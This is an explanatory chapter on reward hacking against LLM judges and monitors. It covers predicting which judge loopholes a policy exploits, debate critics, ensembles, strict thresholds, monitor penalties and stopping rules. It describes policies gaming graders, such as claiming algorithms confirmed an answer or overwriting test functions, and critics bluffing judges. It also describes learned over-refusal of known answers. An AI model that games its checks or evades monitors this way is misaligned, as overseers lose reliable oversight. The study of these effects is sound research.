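A list of a judge's errors doesn't show which of them training will amplify. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin predict this from two measurements they make before training. A trick earns reward only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, so they define a trick's *exposure* as

exposure = samples per training step × share of outputs that use the trick × false-positive rate on the trick

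This is the number of times per step that the trick earns a reward when training begins. Suppose each step uses 256 samples and the judge has two weaknesses:

| | Trick A | Trick B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the policy's outputs | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Exposure | 3.1 | 1.2 |

Trick B is more likely to fool the judge, but exposure predicts that the policy will exploit trick A first. One of the study's runs was nearly identical to this example. In that run, trick A was claiming that advanced algorithms had confirmed the answer, and trick B was claiming that theorems could prove it. The policy began exploiting A at step 60.

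#### How the researchers tested the prediction

Lyu and colleagues asked seven judges, with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, to compare an answer with the correct one. This is easier than grading without an answer key, which Zhou's and Wang's judges had to do. Six of the seven had a balanced accuracy of 93% to 99% on the policy's ordinary answers. The researchers then collected 14 families of known tricks and submitted a typical example of each for 471 problems. One judge, xVerify, accepted each example on at most 0.4% of the problems. The largest judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted "{" on 85% of the problems and almost never accepted any of the other examples.

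The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had produced only 19 tricks in 174,760 responses. At that rate, no trick would have taken hold in a short run, so the researchers *seeded* the tricks by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with tricks. Each family of tricks made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these doses across three versions of the policy, so a trick that was common in one version was rare in another, while the judge's false-positive rate on it stayed the same. This let them separate the effect of how common a trick was from the effect of the judge's false-positive rate. Before training, they measured and recorded each version's exposures, meaning how often it used the tricks, in 4,000 samples, about 5% of what a training run generates.

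The experiment consisted of 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps each. A trick counted as exploited once the share of outputs that used it and were wrong but accepted had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. Tricks were exploited in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first one exploited had the highest exposure. The false-positive rate alone predicted the right trick in 6 of those runs, and frequency alone in 2. Six further runs seeded only two tricks each, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures predicted different tricks, and exposure was right in all six.

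The timing of exploitation was also roughly predictable. In the main runs, the step at which it began was about 280 divided by the exposure, or about step 90 for trick A. In the six further runs, it began about a third earlier than predicted.

Exposure has a smaller advantage in predicting which tricks policies will exploit at all. Across the 24 runs with the four main judges, it separated exploited from unexploited tricks with an AUC of 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the false-positive rate alone. Static accuracy was worse than chance, at 0.379. One judge, fine-tuned as a verifier, was more accurate than the model it was fine-tuned from (0.979 against 0.933), but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one.

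#### Why exploitation needed hard prompts

For the four main judges, the researchers trained every policy version separately on hard and easy problems. The original policy had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts, and each easy one five to seven times. Exploitation occurred in 7 of the 12 runs on hard problems and in none of the runs on easy ones.

GRPO's advantage explains much of this. If the judge accepts a share q of the outputs in a group, each accepted output has an advantage of about √((1 − q)/q). This is 2 when q is 0.2, which is typical of the hard problems, and 0.75 when q is 0.64, which is typical of the easy ones. On easy problems, a trick that the judge accepts 61% of the time also does no better than an ordinary attempt. The study therefore includes a refined score,

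share of outputs × (FPR − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

where q₀ is the judge's acceptance rate for the starting policy's outputs. For trick A, this is 0.019 when q₀ is 0.22 and slightly negative when q₀ is 0.64. The refined score raised the AUC from 0.974 to 0.993. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

#### What exposure does not predict

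Exposure describes the starting policy, so it can't reliably predict what happens after the first trick has spread. Six runs had a second takeover, always by a trick with a higher false-positive rate. When the near-identical run was repeated with another seed, trick B overtook A, although B's initial exposure was only 0.89. Once most outputs use A, the average acceptance rate in a group approaches 61%, so B, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, has a positive advantage. In the original run, B had disappeared from the outputs by then, so A stayed dominant. A tester should therefore treat every trick with a high false-positive rate as a possible successor.

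Blocking the leading trick may not help for long. When a rule rejected the trick that had taken over an earlier run, another took over with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. In three of four runs with one trick blocked, exposure correctly predicted which trick would take over.

The study tested only one policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, and used known tricks that the researchers had made artificially common by seeding the fine-tuning data. In the main runs, about a quarter of the examples were tricks. None of the three control runs without seeding led to exploitation, so the study shows which of several available tricks becomes dominant but not how a policy starts using one. A stronger policy may invent tricks that nobody has listed. The method also depends on rules that recognize a trick in the text, and such rules would miss most of the wrong answers that Wang's judges accepted.

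In the main runs, which used steps of 256 samples, no trick with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. This threshold applies to that batch size, because doubling the batch doubles every exposure but doesn't necessarily make the policy learn twice as fast. The ranking of the tricks doesn't depend on the batch size, so it is safer to carry over than the threshold.

### A recommended order of tests

It makes sense to run the cheapest tests first and to drop a signal as soon as it clearly fails:

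1. Test the scoring software with empty answers, malformed answers, a lone "{" and a few canary cases. A pass means only that later scores are worth reading.

2. Measure the signal's accuracy and both error rates on outputs from the policy it will train, separately for each subject and level of difficulty. Use several right and wrong outputs per prompt, from more than one model. A pass justifies using the signal to compare finished models that nobody trained against it. It doesn't justify choosing the signal with 69% over the one with 60%.

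3. Run best-of-n against a reference measure, and read the highest-scoring wrong outputs. A pass justifies using the signal to select outputs from this policy, on similar prompts, up to the n tested. For a pass/fail judge, this test applies so little pressure that a pass means very little.

4. Calculate exposure on the hardest prompts planned for training, using published tricks and any that turned up in the previous test. A pass justifies starting a training run in which someone watches for these tricks, because it shows that none of them is likely to take over early. For reward models, the average amount by which a trick outscores other outputs for the same prompt could replace the false-positive rate, but nobody has tested this version.

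5. Train a policy from the intended lineage with the intended algorithm, on tasks that have a reference measure and with the controls described earlier. Only a pass here supports a claim of robustness to optimization, and only under the conditions tested. If the budget allows just one such run, the signal that is about to go into use should get it, even if its earlier results were excellent.

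## Changing the signal and testing it again

When a signal fails a training test, the outputs it scored too highly suggest what to change. Changing the judge alone has had limited success. A judge that commits to its own answer first has to be able to solve the problem, panels of similar judges share their mistakes, and policies have learned to fool reasoning judges too. Researchers have therefore also tried adding an opponent that argues against the policy to the judge, combining or retraining reward models, raising the threshold for acceptance, and penalizing or removing suspicious outputs. Each change produces a new signal with its own errors, which the old test does little to measure.

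### Training a critic to argue against the policy

Kenton and colleagues kept the policy, frozen judge and competition mathematics of their judge-only runs and added a critic. One training example runs like this:

1. The policy reads a problem, reasons privately and writes a visible solution.
2. The same model, now with a prompt for the role of critic, reads the problem and the visible solution and writes a short critique.
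3. The judge reads all of this and votes on the final answer as before.
4. If a share r of the votes favors the solution, the solver's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r.

Both roles update the same weights. The developer wants only the solver, so at deployment they keep the first response and never run the critic. Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the work that the critic is even allowed to lie as long as the solutions improve, like a defense attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt.

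A judge alone rewards any wrong answer whose flaw it misses. With a critic, a wrong answer must also get past an opponent that is trained to find flaws and improves along with the solver.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | Reward rises while accuracy and the judge's correlation with the truth fall |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 74.7% | Accuracy levels off, and the correlation holds for much longer |
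| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

The critic recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between the judge and the answer key. This percentage makes a two-point gain look large, and its denominator depends on a single run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They rightly consider the stability more important than the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

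The stability of the debate runs may come partly from slower training. They used a learning rate four times lower than the baseline's, to keep the two roles balanced, and only about half of each batch trained the solutions. If the distance a policy moves were proportional to the learning rate, a whole debate run would move the solver about as far as the first quarter of an equally long baseline run. The paper doesn't include a judge-only run at the lower learning rate, which would show how much of the stability comes from slower training. It also plots its curves against training steps, not KL divergence.

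Slower training is probably not the whole explanation. Accuracy under debate reached a higher peak about 40% of the way through the run and stayed at that level. Kenton and colleagues also had solvers and critics from neighboring checkpoints play each other. Early on, later versions of each role beat earlier opponents more often, but after about 40% of the run neither role improved consistently. The solutions still contained shortcuts, and the solver occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it didn't start impersonating the judge as the baseline did.

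Two simpler repairs failed in the same setting. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking, because the judge chose for reasons other than correctness. Requiring the policy to write short numbered steps lowered the peak and made the later decline steeper. Both changes sound like they should make the judge's task easier, which is a good reason not to adopt a repair just because its rationale is plausible.

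#### A weaker judge and an extra turn

Kenton and colleagues tested the critic under worse conditions by using their weakened judge, which could hardly solve the problems itself. They compared training with the judge alone, with a critique added, and with both a critique and the solver's rebuttal added.

The judge's correlation with the truth held up best with the rebuttal and worst with no critic, and accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge led to nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge with only a critique. Its correlation started lower but fell at a similar rate, so Kenton and colleagues suggest the rate of decline may matter more than the level. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, the rebuttal made no difference.

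Adding a turn also changes how much training each turn gets. In the three-turn version, the first solution is the trained turn in about a third of the examples, compared with half in the two-turn version. Some of the extra stability may therefore come from weaker training pressure on the solutions.

The arguments were also worse than you would expect from the accuracy. The critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver responded with capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw the rebuttal, and the solver's first solutions improved.

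Instructions had little lasting effect on either role. One version of the critic's prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions. The critic often followed it early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded, because conceding earned no reward. In another experiment, the solver's prompt included an instruction to give a wrong answer. Training overrode this too, and accuracy reached about the same peak as without the instruction. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild stress test, because a sentence in a prompt is much easier to unlearn than a tendency acquired in training.

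### When the critic fools the judge

Training also pushes the critic to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs with no limit on length, critiques kept growing longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to accept long critiques whether or not they were right. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted a penalty proportional to any excess. They think that without such a restriction, debate training will end in judge hacking by default.

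This failure is the opposite of the one in the judge-only runs. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so its discrimination is 0.70. A policy that learns to fool the judge might get it to accept 85% of wrong answers, while a critic that learns to fool it might get it to accept only 10% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Discrimination falls to 0.05 in both cases, but with the critic the false-positive rate improves. A tester who tracked only wrongly accepted answers would think the critic had improved the judge.

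The word limit prevents this, but it can also keep a critic that has found a real flaw from explaining it, since a subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to describe. Even at 150 words, the critic sometimes dominated, using bold text and emphatic language, although the solver's accuracy remained stable.

A concurrent experiment produced a milder version of the same failure. It trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct on the harder levels of the public MATH benchmark, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Accuracy rose throughout, and with this judge the debate runs ended with accuracy between that of judge-only training and that of training on the answer key. But in the four-turn version, the judge's agreement with the truth dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mostly because the judge began to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution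 harshly. It often called the solution correct in its first turn, then denounced it in its last, when the solver could no longer reply.

Accuracy kept rising even as the judge rejected more and more correct work, probably because training compares solutions to the same problem with each other. If the judge accepts 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, right answers still earn more on average, though the signal is noisy. The result comes from one random seed, and the researchers had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the judge-only baseline's prompts, so the experiment can't establish how large the benefit is.

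Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results mainly to the task and the models. The Qwen policy could already solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions, so it had little left to learn. They think this led the other team to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton's team trained a policy that had room to improve at both, used more capable models, and updated all of the policy's weights.

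Nobody has tested this account by changing one of these differences while keeping the others fixed. The Qwen paper instead attributes the behavior to the rules of the game, because the critic speaks last and earns reward only by discrediting the solution. It predicts similar behavior with other models and tasks. Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs fit this explanation better than their own, because the critic took over on hard problems with a capable policy until they shortened the critiques. The limit on critique length may therefore explain more of the difference than problem difficulty does. Rerunning the Qwen experiment with a 100-word limit would be a simple way to test this.

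### What a critic can do without training

Training a second role makes reinforcement learning slower and harder to keep stable, so a critic that is only prompted would be preferable if it worked well enough. Elasky and colleagues compared debate against an untrained critic with letting the policy defend its answer unopposed. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings. In those three, macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong answers, rose by 7 to 16 points. The judge's false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, with little change in how often it rejected right answers.

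The critics in the two failed pairings were also better at checking solutions than at producing them, but that wasn't enough because they were no better at checking than the judge. Judges also did less of their own checking when they had a critic. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

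The size of the benefit also depends on the wording of the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt cut the gain in one pairing from 14 points to 7. Rebuttals changed almost nothing, and in the successful pairings the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. This is compatible with the benefit that Kenton and colleagues saw with their weakened judge, because an untrained critic is less likely to bluff and so leaves the solver less to correct.

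Elasky and colleagues ran a static test, measuring verdicts on ordinary answers. The research group Arcadia Alignment went further by applying best-of-n to each side of a debate separately. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A judge scored every combination, and the researchers calculated what would happen if each side picked its best move from up to 10 or 20 candidates.

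On ten programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the judge's approval but reduced accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect. Also selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference on these questions or in the other two domains, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Rebuttals improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but reduced it on proofs, where letting the solver think longer worked better than debate. Generating the full set of moves cost about $500 per question, and the experiment covered only 28 questions, so it could easily have missed small benefits from a stronger critic.

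These results suggest that a frozen critic is enough. Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite from preliminary training runs, in which frozen critics did no better than the judge alone. Different amounts of optimization pressure could explain the disagreement. A frozen judge and a frozen critic together form one frozen signal, and a policy can learn over many updates what gets past both. Best-of-10 sampling doesn't learn from one question to the next, so it may not apply enough pressure to make a frozen critic fail.

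Kenton and colleagues also tested how much a trained critic could contribute. When they used the true answers to reward the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well, but it learned only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the frozen judge to the correct verdict. The critic could evidently recognize errors that it couldn't get the judge to accept, which matches Elasky and colleagues' condition that the judge has to use the criticism. An alternative is for the critic to name a specific point that an external validator, such as a unit test, can check. Researchers have trained policies this way on factual writing and code, but it requires claims that something other than a judge can verify.

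### Combining and retraining reward models

For reward models, the oldest of these repairs is the *ensemble*. The developer trains several reward models, such as by using different random seeds, and combines their scores. For example, three models might give an ordinary good response 5, 5 and 5, and a response with a strange format 2, 2 and 9. The third model alone would prefer the strange response. Averaging the scores gives 5 for the ordinary response and 4.3 for the strange one. Taking the lowest score gives 5 and 2, so an exploit has to work on every model to score highly. A response that all three models overrate, at 9, 9 and 9, still scores higher than the ordinary one under either rule.

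Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. tested such ensembles in 2023. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) summarizes this early work as showing that ensembles reduce the damage from optimizing a learned reward but don't remove it, partly because the members share errors. Each member has to score every output, so larger ensembles need more computation. Measuring before training how often the members overrate the same responses takes little computation and helps show whether an ensemble could be worth using, but the overlap may grow as the policy learns which errors the members share.

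Retraining targets the shared errors directly. After a round of policy training, the developer collects new comparisons on the current policy's outputs, including those that exploited the old reward model, and trains a new reward model using them. Wolf and colleagues found that retraining the reward model prevented the collapse in quality but not all overoptimization, and that each further round helped less.

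They also found that the choice of starting policy for each new round matters. Going back to the original policy was the most reliable choice, although it limits how much the next round can build on earlier progress. Other choices often failed to recover from overoptimization in an early round. A better signal can therefore look ineffective because the policy still has behavior it learned in earlier rounds, and a tester who continues from a damaged checkpoint can't tell whether the signal or the checkpoint caused the poor result.

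The main drawback of retraining is that every round needs fresh labels from a source the policy hasn't learned to fool. Kenton and colleagues therefore expect debate to scale better, since the policy's own abilities help the judge as the policy improves, but they didn't compare the two methods. Labels used for retraining also can't be reused as the test set.

### Accepting only what the judge is sure of

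If a judge estimates how likely an answer is to be correct, the developer can raise the threshold for acceptance. This takes no extra work to implement and reduces the number of wrong answers that earn a reward. It also rejects more right answers, and Yue and Vance show that these rejections can teach the policy something the developer did not intend.

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5, so answering raised the expected reward only when the judge was more than 50% likely to accept the answer. At the usual probability threshold of 0.5, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70% to 80% of the answers the models gave before this training. Llama learned to answer nearly every question and gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when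 trained with the answer key instead of the judge.

The researchers then raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained model's answers. The table shows the results for Llama on one dataset, PopQA. *True reward* uses the same scoring, from 0 to 100, but with the correct answers. The last column covers questions that Llama could answer before training but refused afterwards.

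| Source of the reward | True reward | Capitals of former states refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| Judge, usual threshold | 81.7 | 0% |
| Judge, accepts 50% | 74.3 | 88% |
| Judge, accepts 35% | 69.0 | 98% |

Llama had stopped naming the capitals of states that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia and the Roman Empire, but it still named the capitals of Kazakhstan and the United States. It could still produce the missing answers when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", giving the right capital for 94% of the former states it had declined to answer for.

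The cause was a handful of verdicts. The 750 training questions included twelve capitals of former states that Llama answered correctly, and the judge at its strictest setting rejected eleven of those answers. Its threshold was above 0.98, so it rejected even answers it rated very likely to be correct, such as "Rome" for the Roman Republic, which it gave a probability of 0.96. To confirm this, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections at a more lenient threshold and changed only the verdicts on these twelve answers. Llama then refused 5% of new questions about such capitals when all twelve answers had been accepted, and 90% when all twelve had been rejected.

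A moderate threshold doesn't reliably avoid the problem. When the Qwen judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama already refused 42% of the former capitals it knew, whereas equally strict random rejections removed only 4% to 5%. Most developers would still call this a successful repair, because Llama's true reward was almost unchanged and it gave only a third as many wrong answers as at the usual threshold. A majority vote of five judges, set to the strictest level, removed 85% of these answers for one model and 95% for the other, because the judges rejected the same answers.

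The total number of refusals didn't reveal the effect, because equally strict random rejections would have produced about the same total. To detect it, a tester has to count rejections for each kind of question before training and refusals for each kind afterwards. The effect may be smaller where the policy gets no reward for declining to answer. Yue and Vance studied only short factual answers, with a fairly strong KL penalty, and their one attempt to find the same pattern in a different refusal task was inconclusive.

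To teach a model when to abstain, they also tested a reward that uses no judge. They sampled 32 answers per question from the untrained model and used the majority answer as the key if at least 20 agreed. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On average, this reward scored within 0.2 points of one based on the true answer key, and the models refused only 9% to 11% of the former capitals. It failed where a model was confidently wrong. On one dataset, Qwen's answers reached 50% accuracy only when 29 of the 32 samples agreed, so a threshold of 20 rewarded too many mistakes. Setting the threshold safely still takes some labeled answers.

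### Penalizing or filtering flagged outputs

When the policy has found a recognizable trick, the developer can leave the main signal unchanged and add a *monitor* to check outputs for it. The developer can then either penalize flagged outputs by lowering their reward, so training pushes the policy away from them, or filter them out of the update, so the policy learns nothing from them.

One experiment compared them on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The policy, Qwen3-4B, could overwrite the function that tested its code. It almost never did so at first, but without a monitor it found the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps and eventually cheated on 79% of the test problems. The researchers then tried monitors of different quality, with three runs for each combination of monitor and method.

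With a perfect monitor, both methods worked, and the policy solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Cheating fell to about zero with the penalty and 0.9% with filtering. Some cheating remained because the monitor flagged only outputs that cheated instead of solving the problem. Outputs that overwrote the tests but also contained a correct solution stayed in training, which made overwriting more common.

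With imperfect monitors, filtering failed more often than the penalty, with cheating rising above 20% in four filtering runs and one penalty run. But the penalty harmed ordinary learning more, because it also punished honest solutions the monitor had flagged by mistake. At the same monitor accuracy, filtering left the policy about two percentage points better at programming.

The one penalty run that failed shows how to set the size of a penalty. A correct solution earned 3 points plus 0.5 for its format, an honest failure earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. If the monitor catches a share r of the cheating, an output that cheats earns on average

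3.5 − 3r

At r = 0.9 this is 0.8, which is still more than an honest failure earns. On a problem that the policy can't solve, cheating therefore remains the best option, even though the monitor catches nine attempts in ten. For a penalty P, cheating pays less than honest failure only if

3.5 − P × r < 0.5, or P > 3/r

which is 3.33 at r = 0.9. (This assumes that the monitor never penalizes an honest failure.) A larger penalty makes each false alarm more costly, so the monitor's false-positive rate limits how far a developer can go.

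Filtering fails differently. In one run, the monitor ended up removing more than half of all outputs, most of them wrongly. The few cheating outputs it missed then made up a large part of what remained, and they dominated the update because hardly any other outputs earned a high reward. Cheating can become common this way within a few steps, even if the monitor's accuracy hasn't changed.

The monitor is also an oversight signal that the policy is trained against. In the runs where cheating took hold, its accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to finish. In one of these runs, the policy's answers grew much longer, and the monitor, a prompted Claude Haiku 4.5, was worse at judging long answers. There were too few such runs to show that the policy had learned to evade the monitor. Static accuracy was again a poor predictor of how well a monitor prevented cheating during training. A classifier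 reading the policy's internal activations was right only 80% of the time but prevented all cheating when used for penalties, while one run in three failed with a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time and made its errors at random.

### Retesting under fresh pressure

The quickest way to check a repaired signal is to rescore the outputs that fooled the old one. This is worth doing, but a pass shows only that the repaired signal catches tricks the policy has already found. The experiments with seeded tricks showed that blocking one trick can lead the policy to learn another. The repaired signal therefore has to be used as the reward in a new training run, starting from the original checkpoint.

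The run that tests the changed signal needs at least as much optimization pressure as the run that exposed the old signal's failure. Debate, filtering and a lower learning rate all change how much each step moves the policy, so comparing the runs at equal numbers of steps isn't fair. It helps to plot both signals' curves against KL divergence and to add a control run that keeps the old signal but uses the new learning rate and number of solutions per update. If the changed signal includes a new component that learns, such as a critic, that component also has to train during the test. A test with a frozen critic would not have shown the collapse that made word limits necessary.

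The tester should also check whether the change introduced new errors. A signal that used to accept too much may now reject too much, as happened with the unrestricted critics and the strict thresholds, so the report should give both error rates for each kind of prompt. The test needs new prompts because some errors carry over to them much more than others. Yue and Vance found that, on training questions, a judge rewarded its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the gap was only 3 points, because the policy had memorized individual answers. Its refusals, however, carried over to a whole category. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from their judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from the answer key did. They suggest that a trick that works on the judge can be used on almost any problem, while mathematical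 skill is more specific.

Testing repair after repair also raises the chance that a useless one passes by luck. If a useless repair has a 10% chance of passing a noisy test, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A developer who adjusts word limits, prompts and thresholds until the curve looks good runs the same risk, and has used the reference labels to choose the signal. The version that finally passes needs one more run with new random seeds, on labeled problems that weren't used to choose it.

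## How much degradation is acceptable

Almost every signal gets worse as a policy trains against it, even signals that still produce a better policy. A test therefore needs a stopping rule that states how much decline counts as failure. The tester has to set the rule before the run, because the same results can pass under one reasonable rule and fail under another, and someone who has already seen the results can choose a rule that the signal passes.

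### One run, five rules

The following run is invented. A judge accepts or rejects each output, and the tester compares its verdicts with an answer key at five checkpoints:

| Step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 68% | 71% | 70% | 64% |
| True-positive rate | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| False-positive rate | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
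| Acceptance | 62% | 74% | 82% | 90% | 95% |
| Acceptance minus accuracy (points) | 2 | 6 | 11 | 20 | 31 |
| Discrimination | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Wrong share of accepted outputs | 13% | 15% | 18% | 25% | 34% |

Here is how far five plausible rules would let the run go:

| Rule | Last step that passes | Reason the next step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy no worse than at the start | 400 | – |
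| Accuracy still rising | 200 | It falls from 71% to 70% |
| Discrimination at least half its starting value | 200 | 0.23, with a limit of 0.35 |
| Acceptance at most 10 points above accuracy | 100 | 11 points |
| False-positive rate at most doubled | 100 | 0.50, with a limit of 0.40 |

The first rule passes the whole run because the policy at step 400 is still better than the untrained one. But by then the judge's approval is very weak evidence that an output is correct. At the start, 40% of all outputs were wrong, compared with 13% of the accepted ones. At step 400, the figures are 36% and 34%. Per 1,000 outputs, the judge now wrongly accepts 324, up from 80.

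Definitions from the research literature would set the limit elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues count any decline in the Matthews correlation coefficient as reward hacking. In the invented run, the coefficient drops from 0.71 to 0.60 by step 100, while the policy gains eight points of accuracy. Wang's fooled fraction is 0.19 at step 100 and 0.38 at step 200, so it passes the 0.3 threshold between those steps. Both definitions are good for detecting that a policy has begun to exploit a judge, but they weren't meant to settle whether a developer should accept it.

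### Matching the rule to the use

If the developer uses the judge only to supply the reward during training, the judge's wrong verdicts do harm only through the policy they produce, so the rule should be about the policy. "Accuracy still rising" fits this case because it leaves the developer with the 71% policy, whereas "no worse than the start" would also allow the 64% one.

The rule is hard to apply because measured accuracy is noisy. With 200 fresh labels at each checkpoint, measured accuracy has about a 26% chance of falling between steps 100 and 200, where true accuracy rises by three points, and about a 41% chance of rising between steps 200 and 300, where true accuracy falls. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint usually reduces the noise. The tester can also wait until accuracy has stayed below its best value for two checkpoints in a row, then return to the best checkpoint. In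 the invented run, this would mean training to step 400 and keeping the policy from step 200.

A stricter rule is necessary if the judge will also approve outputs after training, for example by deciding which answers reach users. Of the five rules, the limit on false positives is the most relevant here, but "at most doubled" is a poor threshold. The judge in Zhou's main self-play runs could never have failed that rule, because its false-positive rate started at 0.65 and so could not double. Zhou's run with normal reasoning would have passed the limit on the gap, although the judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

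It is better to start from the largest share w of accepted outputs that may be wrong. With true accuracy A and true-positive rate TPR, the false-positive rate must then satisfy

FPR ≤ w/(1 − w) × A/(1 − A) × TPR

For w = 0.20, the limit at step 200 is 0.58, so the judge passes with 0.50. At step 300, the limit is 0.57 and the judge fails with 0.74. For w = 0.15, the judge narrowly fails even at step 100. The rule also needs a minimum level of discrimination, because if a policy is right 95% of the time, the limit for w = 0.15 is above 1 and a judge that accepts everything would pass. Applying both limits separately to the hardest prompts also helps, since most of the wrong outputs are there.

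A developer could avoid the stricter rule by training on one judge and approving outputs with another. This works only if the second judge's false-positive rate is acceptable on the final policy's outputs. Zhou's results show that judges can become easier to fool even if they never supplied the reward.

### Early stopping as a defence

A late decline is harmless if the judge only supplies the reward and the developer can find the best checkpoint. The developer can keep that checkpoint and delete the rest, so no user encounters the policy from step 400. Only the computation spent after the best checkpoint is wasted.

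Without true labels, however, the developer can't locate the peak, and Kenton and colleagues warn that overshooting it leads to significant losses. In the invented run, acceptance rises by 12, 8, 8 and 5 points between checkpoints, and the developer can't tell from these gains that the peak is at step 200. The gains would look similar if the policy were running out of problems it could learn to solve.

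The objection is decisive if a developer has no reference measure, but weaker if the developer can pay experts to label a few hundred outputs at several checkpoints. Those labels would reveal a collapse, though not a one-point decline. The precision the developer needs depends on the shape of the peak. In the invented run, stopping anywhere between steps 100 and 300 gives at least 68%, so a rough guess at when to stop is enough. In the GRPO runs against a flawed checker described earlier, correctness collapsed within 320 sampled responses, so a guess would very likely have come too late.

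Early stopping helps much less when the judge is also used to approve outputs. Between steps 100 and 300, accuracy barely changes, but the false-positive rate more than doubles. At the policy's best checkpoint, the judge accepts half of all wrong answers, so stopping there preserves the policy's quality but doesn't make the judge's verdicts reliable.

A developer can also rewind to a checkpoint from before the decline, repair the judge or the training prompts, and resume training. The reference measure never enters the reward, so no update trains the policy to fool it. But repeated rewinding, like testing many repairs, still selects for runs whose faults the reference happens to miss. A final check with new labels, and preferably a different kind of reference, reduces this risk.

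### Rate of decline or level

Kenton and colleagues suggest, based on their runs with a weakened judge, that the rate at which a judge's discrimination declines may matter more than its level. No published experiment seems to have varied the two independently, and which matters more must depend partly on the length of the run. Suppose judge X starts with a discrimination of 0.70 and loses 0.15 every 100 steps, while judge Y starts at 0.40 and loses 0.02 every 100 steps. X is the better judge until about step 230, but by step 400 it has fallen to 0.10 and Y is still at 0.32.

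Developers have good reason to prefer a judge whose discrimination is low but steady to one whose discrimination is high but falling. If a judge's errors are mostly noise, they slow learning, but more samples can compensate. If discrimination halves, the developer needs roughly four times as many samples to compare outputs with the same precision. More samples don't help if discrimination is falling because training favors the outputs the judge gets wrong.

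But a discrimination above zero, or above half its starting value, doesn't show that further training will help. In the invented run, accuracy falls between steps 300 and 400 even though the judge is still more likely to accept right outputs than wrong ones. This can happen because the policy learns ways of answering and can't choose to be right. On a hard problem, an honest attempt might succeed 30% of the time. If the judge accepts 97% of right answers and 20% of honest mistakes, the attempt's average reward is 0.43. A trick that the judge accepts 90% of the time gets about twice that, even though the judge accepts its wrong answers less often than right ones.

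The level of degradation is therefore the right basis for deciding whether to use a judge's verdicts now, and its rate of change is more useful for deciding when to check again. At step 100 the false-positive rate is 0.35 and has been rising by 0.15 per 100 steps. At that pace it reaches the limit of 0.40 after another 33 steps, so a tester who waits until step 200 will find out too late. Linear extrapolation is only a rough guide, because degradation can speed up or level off. The false-positive rate rises by 0.24 between steps 200 and 300, while the fooled fraction for Wang's 7B judge levelled off at about 0.4.

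### How much margin to leave

Part of the margin has to cover measurement error. At step 100, a sample of 200 outputs contains about 64 wrong ones. A measured false-positive rate of 0.35 then has a 95% interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.47, which includes the limit of 0.40. A cautious rule requires the whole interval to lie below the limit, which would take about 350 wrong outputs, or 1,100 labels in total. With fewer labels, the tester must either stop earlier or accept a real chance that the judge's false-positive rate already exceeds the limit.

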